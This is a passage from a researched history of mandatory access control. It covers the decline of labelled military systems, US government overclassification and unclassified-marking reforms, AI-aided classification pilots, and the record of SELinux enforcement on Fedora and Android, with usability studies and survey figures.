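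The delays did damage, especially in the upper classes, but they can't explain the whole failure. Vendors of C2 products went through the same process, and evaluators demanded detailed design documents that the Orange Book did not require at that class. The vendors hired staff to write them because agencies had to buy C2 systems. Vendors also got dozens of labelled products through evaluation, but most customers did not use the labels.

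The purchasing rules didn't help the market. Schaefer describes an Air Force request for a B2 system that a purchasing officer rejected as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. Schell's ordered scale was supposed to make purchasing decisions easy, but other buyers demanded A1 for machines that would run at system high, where Schaefer thought B1 would have been enough.

Lipner's main explanation is weak demand, and demand was weak partly because computers got cheaper. The Anderson panel had justified its research programme by the cost of doing without shared machines. That argument became much weaker once computers were cheap enough that buying a second one was less trouble than running a labelled one.

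Usability explains more. In his history, Lipner says the Military Message Experiment showed that a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable, which is harsher than what most of its users told Wilson and colleagues. But other evidence supports him. Schaefer travelled to the Pentagon every week in 1967 and 1968 to help people convert databases for ADEPT-50, and he recalls that its high-water mark confused and frustrated them. The system raised the label on each new file and restricted access to the file to people who had permission for every file opened in that session. Soon the only person who qualified was often the user who had created the file.

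On the other hand, Digital's developers used their own labelled system for about a year and a half, and Lipner found the experience acceptable. He also cites informal reports that the labels on Multics were useful at the Air Force Data Service Center. How often the work crosses levels may explain these differing experiences. People can tolerate labels when they stay at one level for hours at a time, but they have difficulty when they must combine files with different labels or repeatedly confirm that information may move to a lower level.

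Commercial work crosses such boundaries all the time. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher who contributed a dissenting statement to Neumann's report, asks how an online shop would run under label rules. Visitors from the internet are Unclassified, so the web server has to be Unclassified too, and it can't read any protected customer records. Keeping customers' data apart would require a separate category for each customer. A trusted subject would have to identify each visitor and start a copy of the server with the right label. The billing computer needs card numbers from every customer, so it would also need an exemption. Bellovin tried to build a label-based system for sensitive data at AT&T around 1999 and gave up. It needed guards throughout, and he had no assurance that the many people writing them would get them right.

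His example goes beyond usability and suggests that the model describes the wrong problem for most organisations. Lipner largely agrees, writing in the same report that complexity and poor usability make the model impractical or insufficient for almost all applications, and that this was probably a major reason so few customers wanted to buy. Van Vleck calls labels in large shared computers "very expensive, frustrating, and ineffective".

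Bell did not accept that the model was at fault. In 1988 he had answered McLean that a model is an abstraction for studying a problem, and in a later talk he applied the same standard to his own work. According to a summary by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, he said that a model's general principles are not useful until someone applies them, and that he wanted concrete examples before approving a policy. In 2005 he held that the early work had identified principles of security that still applied. That may well be true of the reference monitor, which does not depend on military labels, but it doesn't answer Bellovin's objection, which is about the policy the monitor enforces.

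Schaefer defends the Orange Book on different grounds. He still thinks its ordered classes were better than the international scheme that replaced it, in which buyers and vendors can write their own requirements. He also complains that a generation later almost nothing on the market protected data as well as the B2 version of Multics. Schell goes further and argues that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, but Smith had used Multics systems that received fixes over the years. Bellovin reread the Orange Book after the Internet Worm of 1988, a program that spread across thousands of machines, and concluded that nothing in the book would have stopped it.

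Neumann, who worked on Multics from 1965, sympathises most with the original aim, but even he calls full multilevel systems and networks "a pipe dream". He thinks the early designs relied too heavily on software kernels and took the hardware for granted. He would start again with CHERI, a processor design he has helped develop, which restricts each piece of software to the memory it has explicit permission to use. Even then he would limit labelled systems to small, physically protected sites with narrow tasks. He does not expect anyone to build them soon, though he suspects national security agencies may need a few within ten years.

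## Overclassification by people and organisations, 1990s to the present

Mandatory access control can only enforce the labels people assign. The US government has the longest public record of how officials choose labels, because commissions and inspectors have studied the question for decades. They broadly agree that officials classify too much, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why officials label too high

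Officials may face discipline or prosecution if a document they marked too low gets out, but they rarely hear about the ones they marked too high. The consequences of marking too high fall on other people, such as a colleague in another agency who never sees a warning, or a reviewer who has to decide decades later whether the public may read the document.

In 1994 Congress created a commission on government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. According to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the commission's 1997 report, classifiers gave less weight to the drawbacks of secrecy than to its benefits. The commission described a "default" to classify, with staff acting "more by rote than by reason".

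A little arithmetic shows how strong this bias can be. Let p be the probability that a paragraph is truly sensitive, H the harm if it gets out, and C the cost to others of restricting it needlessly. Restricting it makes sense overall when pH > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If H is nine times C, the official should restrict the paragraph when the chance that it is sensitive exceeds 10 percent. But suppose the official feels half of H, through the threat of punishment, and only a hundredth of C. The threshold falls to 0.01C / (0.01C + 0.5H), or about one chance in 450. If the official feels none of C, any risk is enough to justify restricting the paragraph. These numbers are invented, and many officials care about more than their careers, but honest people who respond to the penalties they face will still choose labels that are too high.

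The bias toward overclassification depends on who bears its consequences. Officers in the Navy's message trial had to downgrade their own overclassified drafts, but most government classifiers never have to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, proposes financial incentives to make up for this. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify would pay penalties, and staff who successfully challenged a classification in good faith could win awards.

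### How new documents inherit old labels

Only a few officials may make the initial decision that a piece of information is secret. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small office at the National Archives, checks how agencies use this power. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* counted 4,007 people who held it, and its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661. These officials record their decisions in classification guides for everyone else.

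Most other people with a clearance can classify derivatively, which means carrying existing markings into a new document when they quote, summarise or rework classified material. If an analyst draws on a Secret report due for release in 2035 and a Confidential cable due for release in 2040, the new paper takes the higher level and the later date. It is therefore Secret until 2040, which makes it more restricted than either source. Computer systems that use a high-water mark combine labels automatically in much the same way.

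A person can label a new paper more accurately than the machine can, because a person can tell which parts of a source they used. Portion markings help by giving each paragraph its own label. If the analyst used only an unclassified paragraph of the Secret report, that report is no reason to mark the new paper Secret. Without portion markings, the analyst has to consult a guide or copy the label on the cover.

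The guides are often poor. ISOO examined nine in the 2024 fiscal year and found that eight failed at least one requirement. Two did not give a level for each element of information. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. One agency had a guide that met the rules, but none of the employees whom inspectors interviewed knew it existed. For an employee who doesn't know about the guide, the obvious choice is to copy the old marking.

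Derivative decisions greatly outnumber original ones. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original, according to ISOO figures cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some derivative decisions involve hardly any thought. At one agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents, ISOO's inspectors found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

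Reducing the number of original classifiers therefore does little to reduce how much gets classified. It may improve the first decision, but people who have no power to change that decision will still repeat any mistake in it in their own work.

### What the figures measure

The longest data series counts decisions to classify. *Summer 1997 Update* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) put new classification actions at about 3 million a year, then a record low. They had risen to 15.6 million by 2004, then fell to 14.2 million in 2005 (Aftergood, *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop*, 2006). Between 2004 and 2017, original decisions fell by five-sixths, from 351,150 to 58,501, while derivative decisions more than tripled.

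An increase in classification decisions does not necessarily mean that the decisions got worse. Two wars and the growth of classified networks produced more secret material, and agencies did not count emails and other electronic documents consistently. Aftergood pointed out that ISOO's annual figures could not be used to assess overclassification. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor.

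Inspectors who read documents come closer to measuring errors. In the 2024 fiscal year ISOO reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and other documents had the wrong declassification date or named the wrong authority, so the 34 percent is not an overclassification rate. The inspectors also checked whether documents were classified too high or too low, but ISOO did not publish a separate rate for either. The sample was small, and four of the five agencies mainly used classified information that other agencies had produced.

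Government employees can also challenge a classification they think is wrong. In 2017 they brought hundreds of challenges, and reviewers upheld 8 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group (FAS, 2018). The share of all secrets that are overclassified could be higher or lower. Employees picked documents they already doubted, which pushes the rate up, but government reviewers judged the challenges and may have favoured the original decision. Most of the challenges also came from just a few agencies.

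The much higher percentages often quoted are guesses. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both had seen a great deal of classified material, but neither had drawn a sample or asked a second reader to check. Kean had also read mostly about events several years old, and secrets tend to become less sensitive with age.

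The Moynihan Commission did not produce a rate either. It reported that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. Secret's large share might reflect habit, especially as the levels depend on vague distinctions between "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage", but it might equally reflect what the documents contain. The commission found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce the amount of classification.

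The case for widespread overclassification therefore depends on agreement among insiders, including some with little reason to exaggerate. ISOO's director told the president in 2025 that overclassification was a "longstanding systemic" issue. An August 2026 Air Force notice describes high error rates and frequent overclassification in the Pentagon's own process. This evidence supports the view that the problem is common and persistent, but it can't show whether it is getting worse or whether any particular reform has helped.

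Few reforms have gone far enough to test. The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to set the rules for secrecy by law, because secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret" (quoted in Government Executive, *Panel*, 1997). Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out (National Security Archive, 2016). A White House review that began in 2022 identified some improvements but had led to no new policy by the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

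### The loosening after September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, chaired by Kean, found that agencies had held pieces of information about the attackers without putting them together. Its 2004 final report concluded that security policies encouraged overclassification and excessive compartmentalisation, a finding that the Center for American Progress discussed in *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*. The commission also blamed incentives, because officials could be punished for sharing information and gained little from it, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much.

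Agencies were already starting to share more information. In March 2004 the National Security Agency told its staff about a new team for "horizontal integration", meaning wider sharing of raw data and analysis. NSA's *New IPT* (2004) quotes the agency's leaders: "It is not about the need to know, but rather the need to share."

Later that year JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the same subject and proposed that agencies estimate the risk of each disclosure, decide how much total risk they could accept, and share information up to that limit. One unit of risk might be the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. This would have made excessive withholding visible, because an agency that stayed below its limit would be sharing less than it had agreed was safe. JASON did not measure how much officials overclassified.

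Opening access was easier than pricing it. A clearance alone had never been enough to see a document, since the reader was also supposed to need it for their work. The Moynihan Commission warned in 1997 that this need-to-know rule was getting harder to enforce as agencies put documents on shared networks. After 2001 the agencies had strong reasons to enforce it less.

The documents that Edward Snowden disclosed included the 2004 notice about sharing, which The Intercept published online as *New IPT* (2018). Snowden could collect so much partly because of wider sharing, but also because he was a contractor working as a system administrator, a job that brings unusual access even in a strict organisation.

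Overclassification made the choice between secrecy and sharing harder than necessary. The Moynihan Commission had quoted the Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart on the danger: "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified." If agencies had kept the restrictive labels for the most damaging secrets, they could have shared the rest and guarded a smaller amount more closely. Instead they had to relax limits on a large amount of material whose labels were not a reliable guide to what mattered.

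Some of the September 11 commission's records remain classified, against its stated wishes. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings. The board, which advises the president and Congress on releasing records, regards these cases as typical of wider failings.

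### More than 50 markings for unclassified information

Much government information, such as tax records, police files and companies' trade secrets, is neither classified nor public. Agencies had no central scheme for marking it, so they invented their own labels. By the 2000s there were more than 50, including For Official Use Only, Law Enforcement Sensitive, and Sensitive but Unclassified. Some civilian agencies stamped papers "Confidential" in the everyday sense. When those papers reached the National Archives, they looked like national security secrets.

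Each marking probably made sense to the office that created it, but together they left recipients in other agencies unable to tell what a label required. ISOO describes the results as inconsistent protection, unclear or needlessly strict limits on who could receive a document, and obstacles to authorized sharing.

In 2010 President Obama ordered a single scheme called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Agencies had until the end of 2020 to put their own CUI policies in place. ISOO's figures for 82 departments and agencies at the end of fiscal year 2024 were as follows.

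| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical protection | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Protection of computer systems | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The agencies reported their own progress, so actual progress may be worse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its policy at the end of 2029, nine years late. Even the National Archives, which runs the scheme, did not expect to complete its own until January 2026. ISOO blames the delays on the pandemic and on the 2022 White House review, which led many agencies to slow down and wait for new rules.

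The confusion extends to government contractors. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, writes that they still struggle to work out what they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. The Pentagon had planned to require many contractors to obtain outside certification that their computers could protect such information. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that the Pentagon halted that requirement in July 2026 but kept self-assessments.

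The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), critics focused on the burden for small companies, but the industry also complained of inconsistent CUI markings. A contractor who can't tell which files are CUI must either pay to protect everything or risk missing something. Outside certification would not solve that problem, because it covers how the contractor protects files, not whether they are marked correctly.

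In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defence secretary withhold CUI from disclosure under public-records laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. At present the marking mainly sets rules for how colleagues handle a record. If it could also keep the record from the public, officials who feared embarrassment would have more reason to overlabel.

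### When officials go around the system

People who find an approved system too awkward can move their conversations to another one. Kurt Volker, a US diplomat, said he had texted from his personal phone because the password on his government phone "always seemed to drop". In March 2020, with ministers isolating at home, the British cabinet met on Zoom, a commercial video service. The prime minister posted a screenshot that showed the meeting's ID number.

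A more serious case came in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send details of US air strikes in Yemen to a group of senior officials. One of them had added a journalist by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth had sent the information from a personal phone about two to four hours before the strikes, over a network not approved for it. It also recommended that the military command involved review its procedures to ensure proper portion marking.

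The same office's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) looked at the wider use of messaging systems that the department does not control. Signal encrypts messages well, but it does not enforce classification labels, so nothing in the app could have stopped a classified detail from reaching someone without a clearance.

In all of these cases, the approved channel took more effort than an ordinary phone. Overclassification increases that effort by forcing more routine business into the approved channel. Still, none of the cases proves that strict labels drove people away. A faulty password is a usability problem, the pandemic would have disrupted cabinet meetings under any rules, and a phone app was a convenient way to reach everyone in Hegseth's group, which included people from several departments. The workarounds also make the official system appear to be working, because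 messages sent outside it don't go through the label checks.

### Company labels and automatic labelling

Companies use a milder version of the same idea. Office software can attach a sensitivity label such as Public, General or Confidential to a file or email, and then encrypt it or block certain kinds of sharing. In Microsoft's Purview, a widely used product, an administrator can choose a default label for new documents and require users to give a reason before they lower or remove a label. Purview has no such requirement for raising a label, so it can give users a weaker form of the government official's incentive to overclassify.

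Independent figures on how well file labelling works are scarce. Vendors of labelling tools publish some, but they have a commercial interest in the results and draw their data from their own customers. Even a high share of labelled files would mean little if most carried the default label, such as General, because the label doesn't show whether the author considered it. A good test would be to have experts label a random sample of files without seeing the existing labels, then count how many of those labels were too high and how many too low.

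Software that chooses the label itself could remove some of the bias that comes from people protecting their careers or getting bored with paperwork. But someone has to decide how cautious the software should be. Suppose 2 percent of a million documents are truly sensitive, and the tool has two possible settings.

| | Cautious setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents it catches | 99% | 90% |
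| Harmless documents it restricts by mistake | 10% | 1% |
| Sensitive documents missed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless documents restricted | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of restricted documents that are harmless | 83% | 35% |

A security manager who will take the blame for every leak, but hears few complaints about overclassification, will choose the cautious setting. The incentive to overclassify has moved from thousands of employees to one person. This helps because an organisation can inspect a single setting, test it on a sample and change it in an afternoon, but a bad choice affects every document at once.

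If developers train a classification tool on documents that officials have already classified, it will learn to reproduce their decisions, including the overcautious ones. High agreement with past labels would then show only that the tool imitates those officials well.

The Pentagon is about to try this on a large scale. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo ordering a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) within six months. ACME is a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. According to the Air Force notice, hundreds of officials now classify information with outdated programs, and the backlog of paper records is about 140 million pages. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the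 department was rolling out the system by late November.

If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions. This could help with the weak guides that ISOO found, since staff would no longer have to search for the right document or guess what it meant. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has already taken a small step in this direction by putting its consolidated guide into a searchable online tool. But software cannot supply a reason that the original classifier never wrote down. Where a guide is vague, ACME's developers or the officials who oversee it will have to decide what it means, and their caution will influence that decision.

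Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary might work out a secret by combining several releases that each looked harmless. That last risk is hard to manage with a tool that assesses documents one at a time. A cautious official can also credibly cite it to restrict almost anything, because nearly any fact might help reveal a secret when combined with others.

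## Mandatory control in everyday operating systems, 2000 to the present

Mandatory access control reached ordinary computers in a form that does not require users to classify anything. In December 2000 the National Security Agency released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a free addition to the Linux operating system. Linux's developers merged it into the main version in 2003. SELinux can enforce military levels, but on most machines it serves to limit the damage when an attacker takes over a program. Its labels describe what a file or program is for, and the operating system's publisher normally chooses them.

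### How type enforcement works

SELinux gives every file and every running program a type. A web server might have the type `httpd_t`, and the pages it serves might have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. SELinux blocks any access that no rule allows. This rule lets the server read its pages:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { open read getattr };
```

Suppose an attacker finds a bug in the server and uses it to open a letter in someone's home directory, where files have the type `user_home_t`. No rule lets `httpd_t` read that type, so SELinux refuses and adds an entry to its log. In shortened form, the entry looks like this:

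```
denied { read } comm="httpd" name="letter.txt"
scontext=httpd_t tcontext=user_home_t tclass=file
```

SELinux blocks the server from reading the letter even if the letter's owner has let everyone read it, or if the server runs as root, the account that ordinary Linux permissions do not restrict.

Unlike Secret and Top Secret, SELinux types have no order. Reading a file does not change a program's type, and a new file usually takes its type from the folder it is in, whatever the program has read. This prevents label creep, but it also means that SELinux does not track information once a program has read it. If the rules let a backup program read payroll files and write to a shared folder, everyone with access to the folder may be able to read the payroll data.

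Type enforcement also needs many more rules. Bell and LaPadula's model can compare any two labels without a list, whereas an SELinux policy must list each permitted combination. A policy with 300 program types and 1,000 file types, for example, has 300,000 possible pairs. For each pair that needs access, someone has to decide whether to allow reading, writing or both.

### Fedora's retreat from the strict policy

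Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, included SELinux in its second release in May 2004. The policy was strict, meaning it covered every program, including those users ran themselves. Testing exposed hundreds of problems. The developers concluded that a single strict policy could not suit all the ways people used Fedora, and that anyone who changed the default installation would need expert help to keep it working. They left SELinux off by default in that release.

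The next release, in November 2004, turned SELinux on with a "targeted" policy. It confined about a dozen network services, such as the web server, and gave nearly everything else a type called `unconfined_t`, which lets a program do almost anything that ordinary permissions allow. Red Hat's commercial Linux adopted the same approach in 2005. Later releases confined many more services, but Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) noted in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* that most programs users started themselves still ran unconfined.

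Fedora openly wrote a narrower policy, so this was not decay in the sense of a gap between the written policy and its enforcement. But the new policy gave up a good deal of protection. A malicious game that a user downloads and runs can read that user's letters, much as Harry's text editor could read Dick's files. In return, Fedora could leave enforcement on for the services attackers could reach over a network, and most owners never noticed it.

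### Programs trusted to ignore the levels

SELinux's optional military levels brought back the trusted subjects of earlier military systems. *From Trusted to Secure* (Hicks, Rueda and colleagues, 2007) found that 30 to 40 SELinux types had special privileges to handle data at several levels. The paper's list for Fedora's fifth release contains 34 programs, including the tools that change passwords, install software and accept remote logins, and a machine would be of little use without most of them.

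One of the 34 is logrotate, which archives old log files. In Hicks and colleagues' example, it is allowed to handle the two lowest levels, s0 and s1. SELinux stops it from reading a user's file at s4, but it can read a log at s1 and write to its configuration file at s0, which anyone can read. SELinux checks both actions but can't detect whether the program copied anything from one file to the other. Logrotate can also run scripts and send logs by email. Hicks and colleagues thought that even a thorough inspection of its code could not establish that it never leaked data, and they reported that the version they examined could leak data.

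They did not blame SELinux for this. An operating system that checks only what goes into and out of a program must either keep sensitive data away from the program or trust the program with it. Type enforcement still limits which files logrotate can reach, even though logrotate is exempt from the levels.

### Permissive mode and rules made from denials

An administrator can switch SELinux from enforcing to permissive mode, which logs violations but allows them. Permissive mode lets developers see what a new policy would block before it breaks anything. The command `setenforce 0` puts the whole machine into permissive mode until the next restart, and a line in a configuration file makes the change permanent. Administrators can also make a single program type permissive while enforcing the rules on everything else, which is much safer but takes a little more knowledge. Some AI agent products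 now have a setting similar to permissive mode, called dry run.

Another tool, `audit2allow`, turns log entries into rules. From the denial above, it would produce:

```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The conversion is mechanical, so if an attacker caused the denial, the new rule permits the same attack next time. The rule also applies to the file's type rather than to the one letter, so SELinux no longer stops the server from reading any file of that type in anyone's home directory.

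Often the policy is right but the file has the wrong label. Say an administrator writes a web page in their home directory and moves it to the server's folder. The file keeps its old type, so the server can't read it. The proper repair is to run `restorecon`, which resets the file's type to the one the policy specifies for that folder. But adding the `audit2allow` rule or running `setenforce 0` would also make the page load, so an administrator who checks only that would see no difference between the three.

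The tools can also produce a whole policy this way. A developer runs an application in permissive mode for a day, collects the denials and converts them all into rules. The resulting policy allows whatever the application did that day, whether or not it should have. Anything the application does only once a month, such as closing the accounts, will fail later and lead the developer to add more rules.

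### How often people switched it off

Many Linux users believe that administrators routinely disable SELinux. The best public figures come from Smolt, a voluntary survey in which Fedora machines reported their hardware and settings. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux disabled on 53 percent of machines, and some people on Fedora's mailing list took this to mean that most users disliked SELinux.

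Daniel Walsh, who worked on SELinux at Red Hat, corrected the survey's figures in *SELinux smolt stats* (Walsh, 2008). He explained that the survey had counted machines as disabled when it had no data on them, and that older Fedora releases had never reported their SELinux status. In the same discussion, James Morris, another SELinux developer, said SELinux was enabled on 94 percent of machines running Fedora 8, the first release to report properly. That figure includes machines in permissive mode.

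By December the survey reported enforcement separately. Chuck Anderson (2008), in *SElinux on upgraded machines*, copied the results to the mailing list:

| Reported status | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | 132,704 | 75.7% |
| Disabled | 17,276 | 9.9% |
| "Targeted" | 14,458 | 8.2% |
| Permissive | 5,484 | 3.1% |
| Not installed | 5,459 | 3.1% |

"Targeted" is the name of a policy, not a status, so those machines may or may not have been enforcing it. The share of machines in enforcing mode was therefore between 76 and 84 percent. Far more owners had disabled SELinux than had left it in permissive mode.

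The survey was large but not representative. Owners chose whether to take part, and Benjamin Kreuter warned on the list against drawing conclusions about Fedora users in general. It also missed most automated installations, as discussed in an exchange with Andrew Farris in *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*. Companies often set up servers that way, and only about 1 percent of the reporting machines were listed as servers. Keeping SELinux on also caused desktop owners little trouble, because the targeted policy hardly affected their programs. The figures refute the idea that most Fedora users turned SELinux off, but they don't show what happened on company servers running unusual software.

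The evidence for servers is mainly anecdotal. Ctrl.blog's *Linode and Vultr no longer disables SELinux in Fedora Server* describes two hosting companies that supplied Fedora machines without working SELinux enforcement. To turn it back on, customers had to change the configuration and relabel the whole system. Both companies later switched to enforcing it by default. According to a Red Hat article, outside software suppliers still ask customers to disable SELinux so that their applications will run, but this happens "less and less". The article gives no count, and Red Hat sells support for SELinux.

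The hosting companies' customers had not chosen to leave their policies unenforced, so some machines ran without SELinux because a supplier had decided it. The Fedora Project guards against this in its own releases with a test that installs the system using the simplest choices and checks that SELinux is in enforcing mode.

### Can people write the rules themselves?

Schreuders and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can write their own policies. They recruited 46 people, mostly information technology students and members of Linux and security groups, and 39 finished. Each participant tried to confine two programs with each of three systems, in random order. The programs were the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had modified to behave like a Trojan horse.

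The systems were SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM. SELinux labels files, while AppArmor, a simpler alternative, lists the file paths each program may use. FBAC-LSM, which Schreuders had developed, lets the user choose a description for each program, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and works out most of the permissions from that. The results for Opera were as follows.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
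|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Participants who put a policy into force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Participants who wrote a policy but left it unenforced | 3 of 31 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 39 |
| Enforced policies under which Opera still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |

With SELinux, only about one participant in ten ended up with an enforced policy and a working browser. The tool for writing SELinux policies left each new one in permissive mode, and users had to edit a file by hand to enforce it, which some forgot to do. AppArmor also left policies unenforced if users exited its wizard in a certain way, and most of those users probably did not realise this. Seven SELinux machines would not start afterwards, apparently because of rules that participants had written.

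The Trojan horse exposed a different weakness in AppArmor, which watches a program run and then asks the user to allow or deny each thing it did. Among participants who succeeded in enforcing an AppArmor policy on the game, 74 percent had let the game read the file of scrambled passwords, and 68 percent had given it unrestricted network access. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious.

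The comparison favours a system that one of the researchers built, though they did not tell participants this or name the system when recruiting. The tools date from around 2009, and participants had about an hour with each. Most administrators never write a policy from scratch, because Fedora supplies one. The study is good evidence that people struggle to write and check detailed rules, but it doesn't measure how often administrators give up on SELinux. Schreuders and colleagues expected users to disable a mechanism that stopped their programs from working, but they did not test this.

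Later research has not filled the gap. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), which studies a related Linux security feature, found very little work on how usable such tools are and named Schreuders and colleagues' study as the closest. It also cites interviews with 13 expert Linux users, which suggest that people may abandon an application if its developers remove features to make it safer.

### What administrators do when access fails

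Better evidence exists on how administrators respond when a system wrongly refuses access, although it covers access control in general. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied real cases and found that administrators often worked by trial and error, changing one setting after another until the access went through. Some of these changes allowed more access than the request needed. Xu and colleagues attributed much of the problem to error messages that didn't identify the rule behind the refusal.

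Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) report in *Multiview* that 38.1 percent of cases in that research ended with a new security mistake. They also describe a forum question about a web server's access rules, where the most popular answer was to turn the rules off completely.

In one experiment, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students tried to fix five real access problems. Without help, 44 percent of their fixes were insecure. With a tool that listed several possible repairs and showed what else each would permit, the share fell to 2 percent. The experiment was small and did not involve SELinux, but it suggests that many bad fixes come more from poor information than from indifference to security.

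Shen and colleagues add that users tell an administrator when the system refuses a request but rarely complain about having too much access. This pushes administrators to allow too much, whereas government officials who classify information are pushed to restrict too much. Whether a system drifts toward too much access or too little may depend largely on whose complaints reach the person who can change it.

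### Android's growing policy

Android is the largest case of SELinux enforcement that lasted. Google adopted SELinux in 2013, and billions of devices have since run it. Its history on Android begins much like its history on Fedora. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) describes an early change that made every program type unconfined, which let Google put SELinux on phones without breaking them.

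Google then tightened the policy. Android 4.4 enforced it on four core services. Android 5.0, released in 2014, enforced it on every program, covering more than 60 types. By Android 6.0, Google had removed the unconfined type, while Fedora still has one.

Android's SELinux policy became much harder to understand as it grew. SELinux rules often use shorthand for groups of types and permissions, so counting lines understates how much a policy allows. One line that gives 20 program types four permissions on 10 file types contains 800 separate grants. Im and colleagues expanded the shorthand in successive versions of Android's policy between 2012 and 2018 and found that its complexity had grown exponentially. They warned that people would eventually be unable to understand it without new tools.

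Some of the growth in Android's policy made phones safer. In 2015 researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of bugs in Android's media software that an attacker could exploit by sending a message with a video. Google later split the media software into several programs, each with fewer permissions. That required more types and more rules, but a bug in one program would expose less of the phone. A longer policy can therefore be stricter, even if it is harder to check.

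Early versions of Tizen, a Linux-based system that Samsung used in watches and televisions, had a large and detailed set of mandatory access control rules. Its developers found the rules too hard to maintain, and in version 3 they reduced the labels for the system itself to three broad domains.

Phone makers add their own rules to Google's because their phones have extra hardware and software. Some of their changes to the Android 5.0 policy loosened it and gave attackers more to exploit. *SEPAL* (2021) examined such changes on a larger scale, covering 595,236 custom rules in 774 versions of phone software from 72 makers. A machine-learning program trained on Google's own policy flagged 7,111 of the rules, or 1.2 percent, as granting access they probably should not. The problem was worse in newer versions of Android.

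A flagged rule is not necessarily an exploitable security hole, and one bad rule among hundreds can matter more than the percentage suggests. But the finding shows that decay can continue inside a policy that every phone enforces, because the policy's strictness depends on the rules each phone's maker has added.

### Why Android kept enforcing

Google writes most of Android's policy, so phone owners never have to. Fedora's developers also wrote the policy for their users but still had to leave most programs unconfined, so sparing users this work can't be the whole explanation.

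The uniformity of Android apps probably matters more. Every app goes through the same installer, keeps its data in its own directory and reaches the camera or contacts through the same system services. Google can therefore put millions of apps into a handful of types and write the rules once, without adding any for a new game. Linux programs have traditionally been free to read and write anywhere their user can, and an administrator may install a database in a folder that Fedora's policy writers never considered.

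App developers also had to work within Android's limits from the start. If SELinux blocks something an app tries to do, the app fails on the developer's phone, and the developer has to find another way before release. On a Linux server, the same failure may first appear after installation, when the administrator needs the application working quickly and can change the policy.

Phone makers have a strong commercial reason to pass Google's compatibility tests, because a maker that fails cannot ship Google's own apps, such as its app store. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, which Android engineers first published in 2019, treats security as part of what makes a device compatible with Android. Makers must ship phones in enforcing mode. Google's policy also contains "neverallow" rules, which name permissions that no one may grant, and the tests check that a maker's additions do not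 break them.

The tests are better at keeping enforcement on than at keeping the policy strict. Google can forbid only the mistakes it has thought of, and SEPAL flagged thousands of suspicious rules in software that phone makers had released.

Ordinary Android phones also have no setting for permissive mode, and production versions of the software refuse to start in it. Owners who want it have to unlock the phone and install modified software, which few people do. This stops owners from casually turning off enforcement, but it may matter less than it seems. Fedora users could turn SELinux off with a single command, yet at least three-quarters of those in the survey had left it enforcing. If Google had removed the setting but kept a policy that broke popular apps, it would probably have had to loosen the policy.

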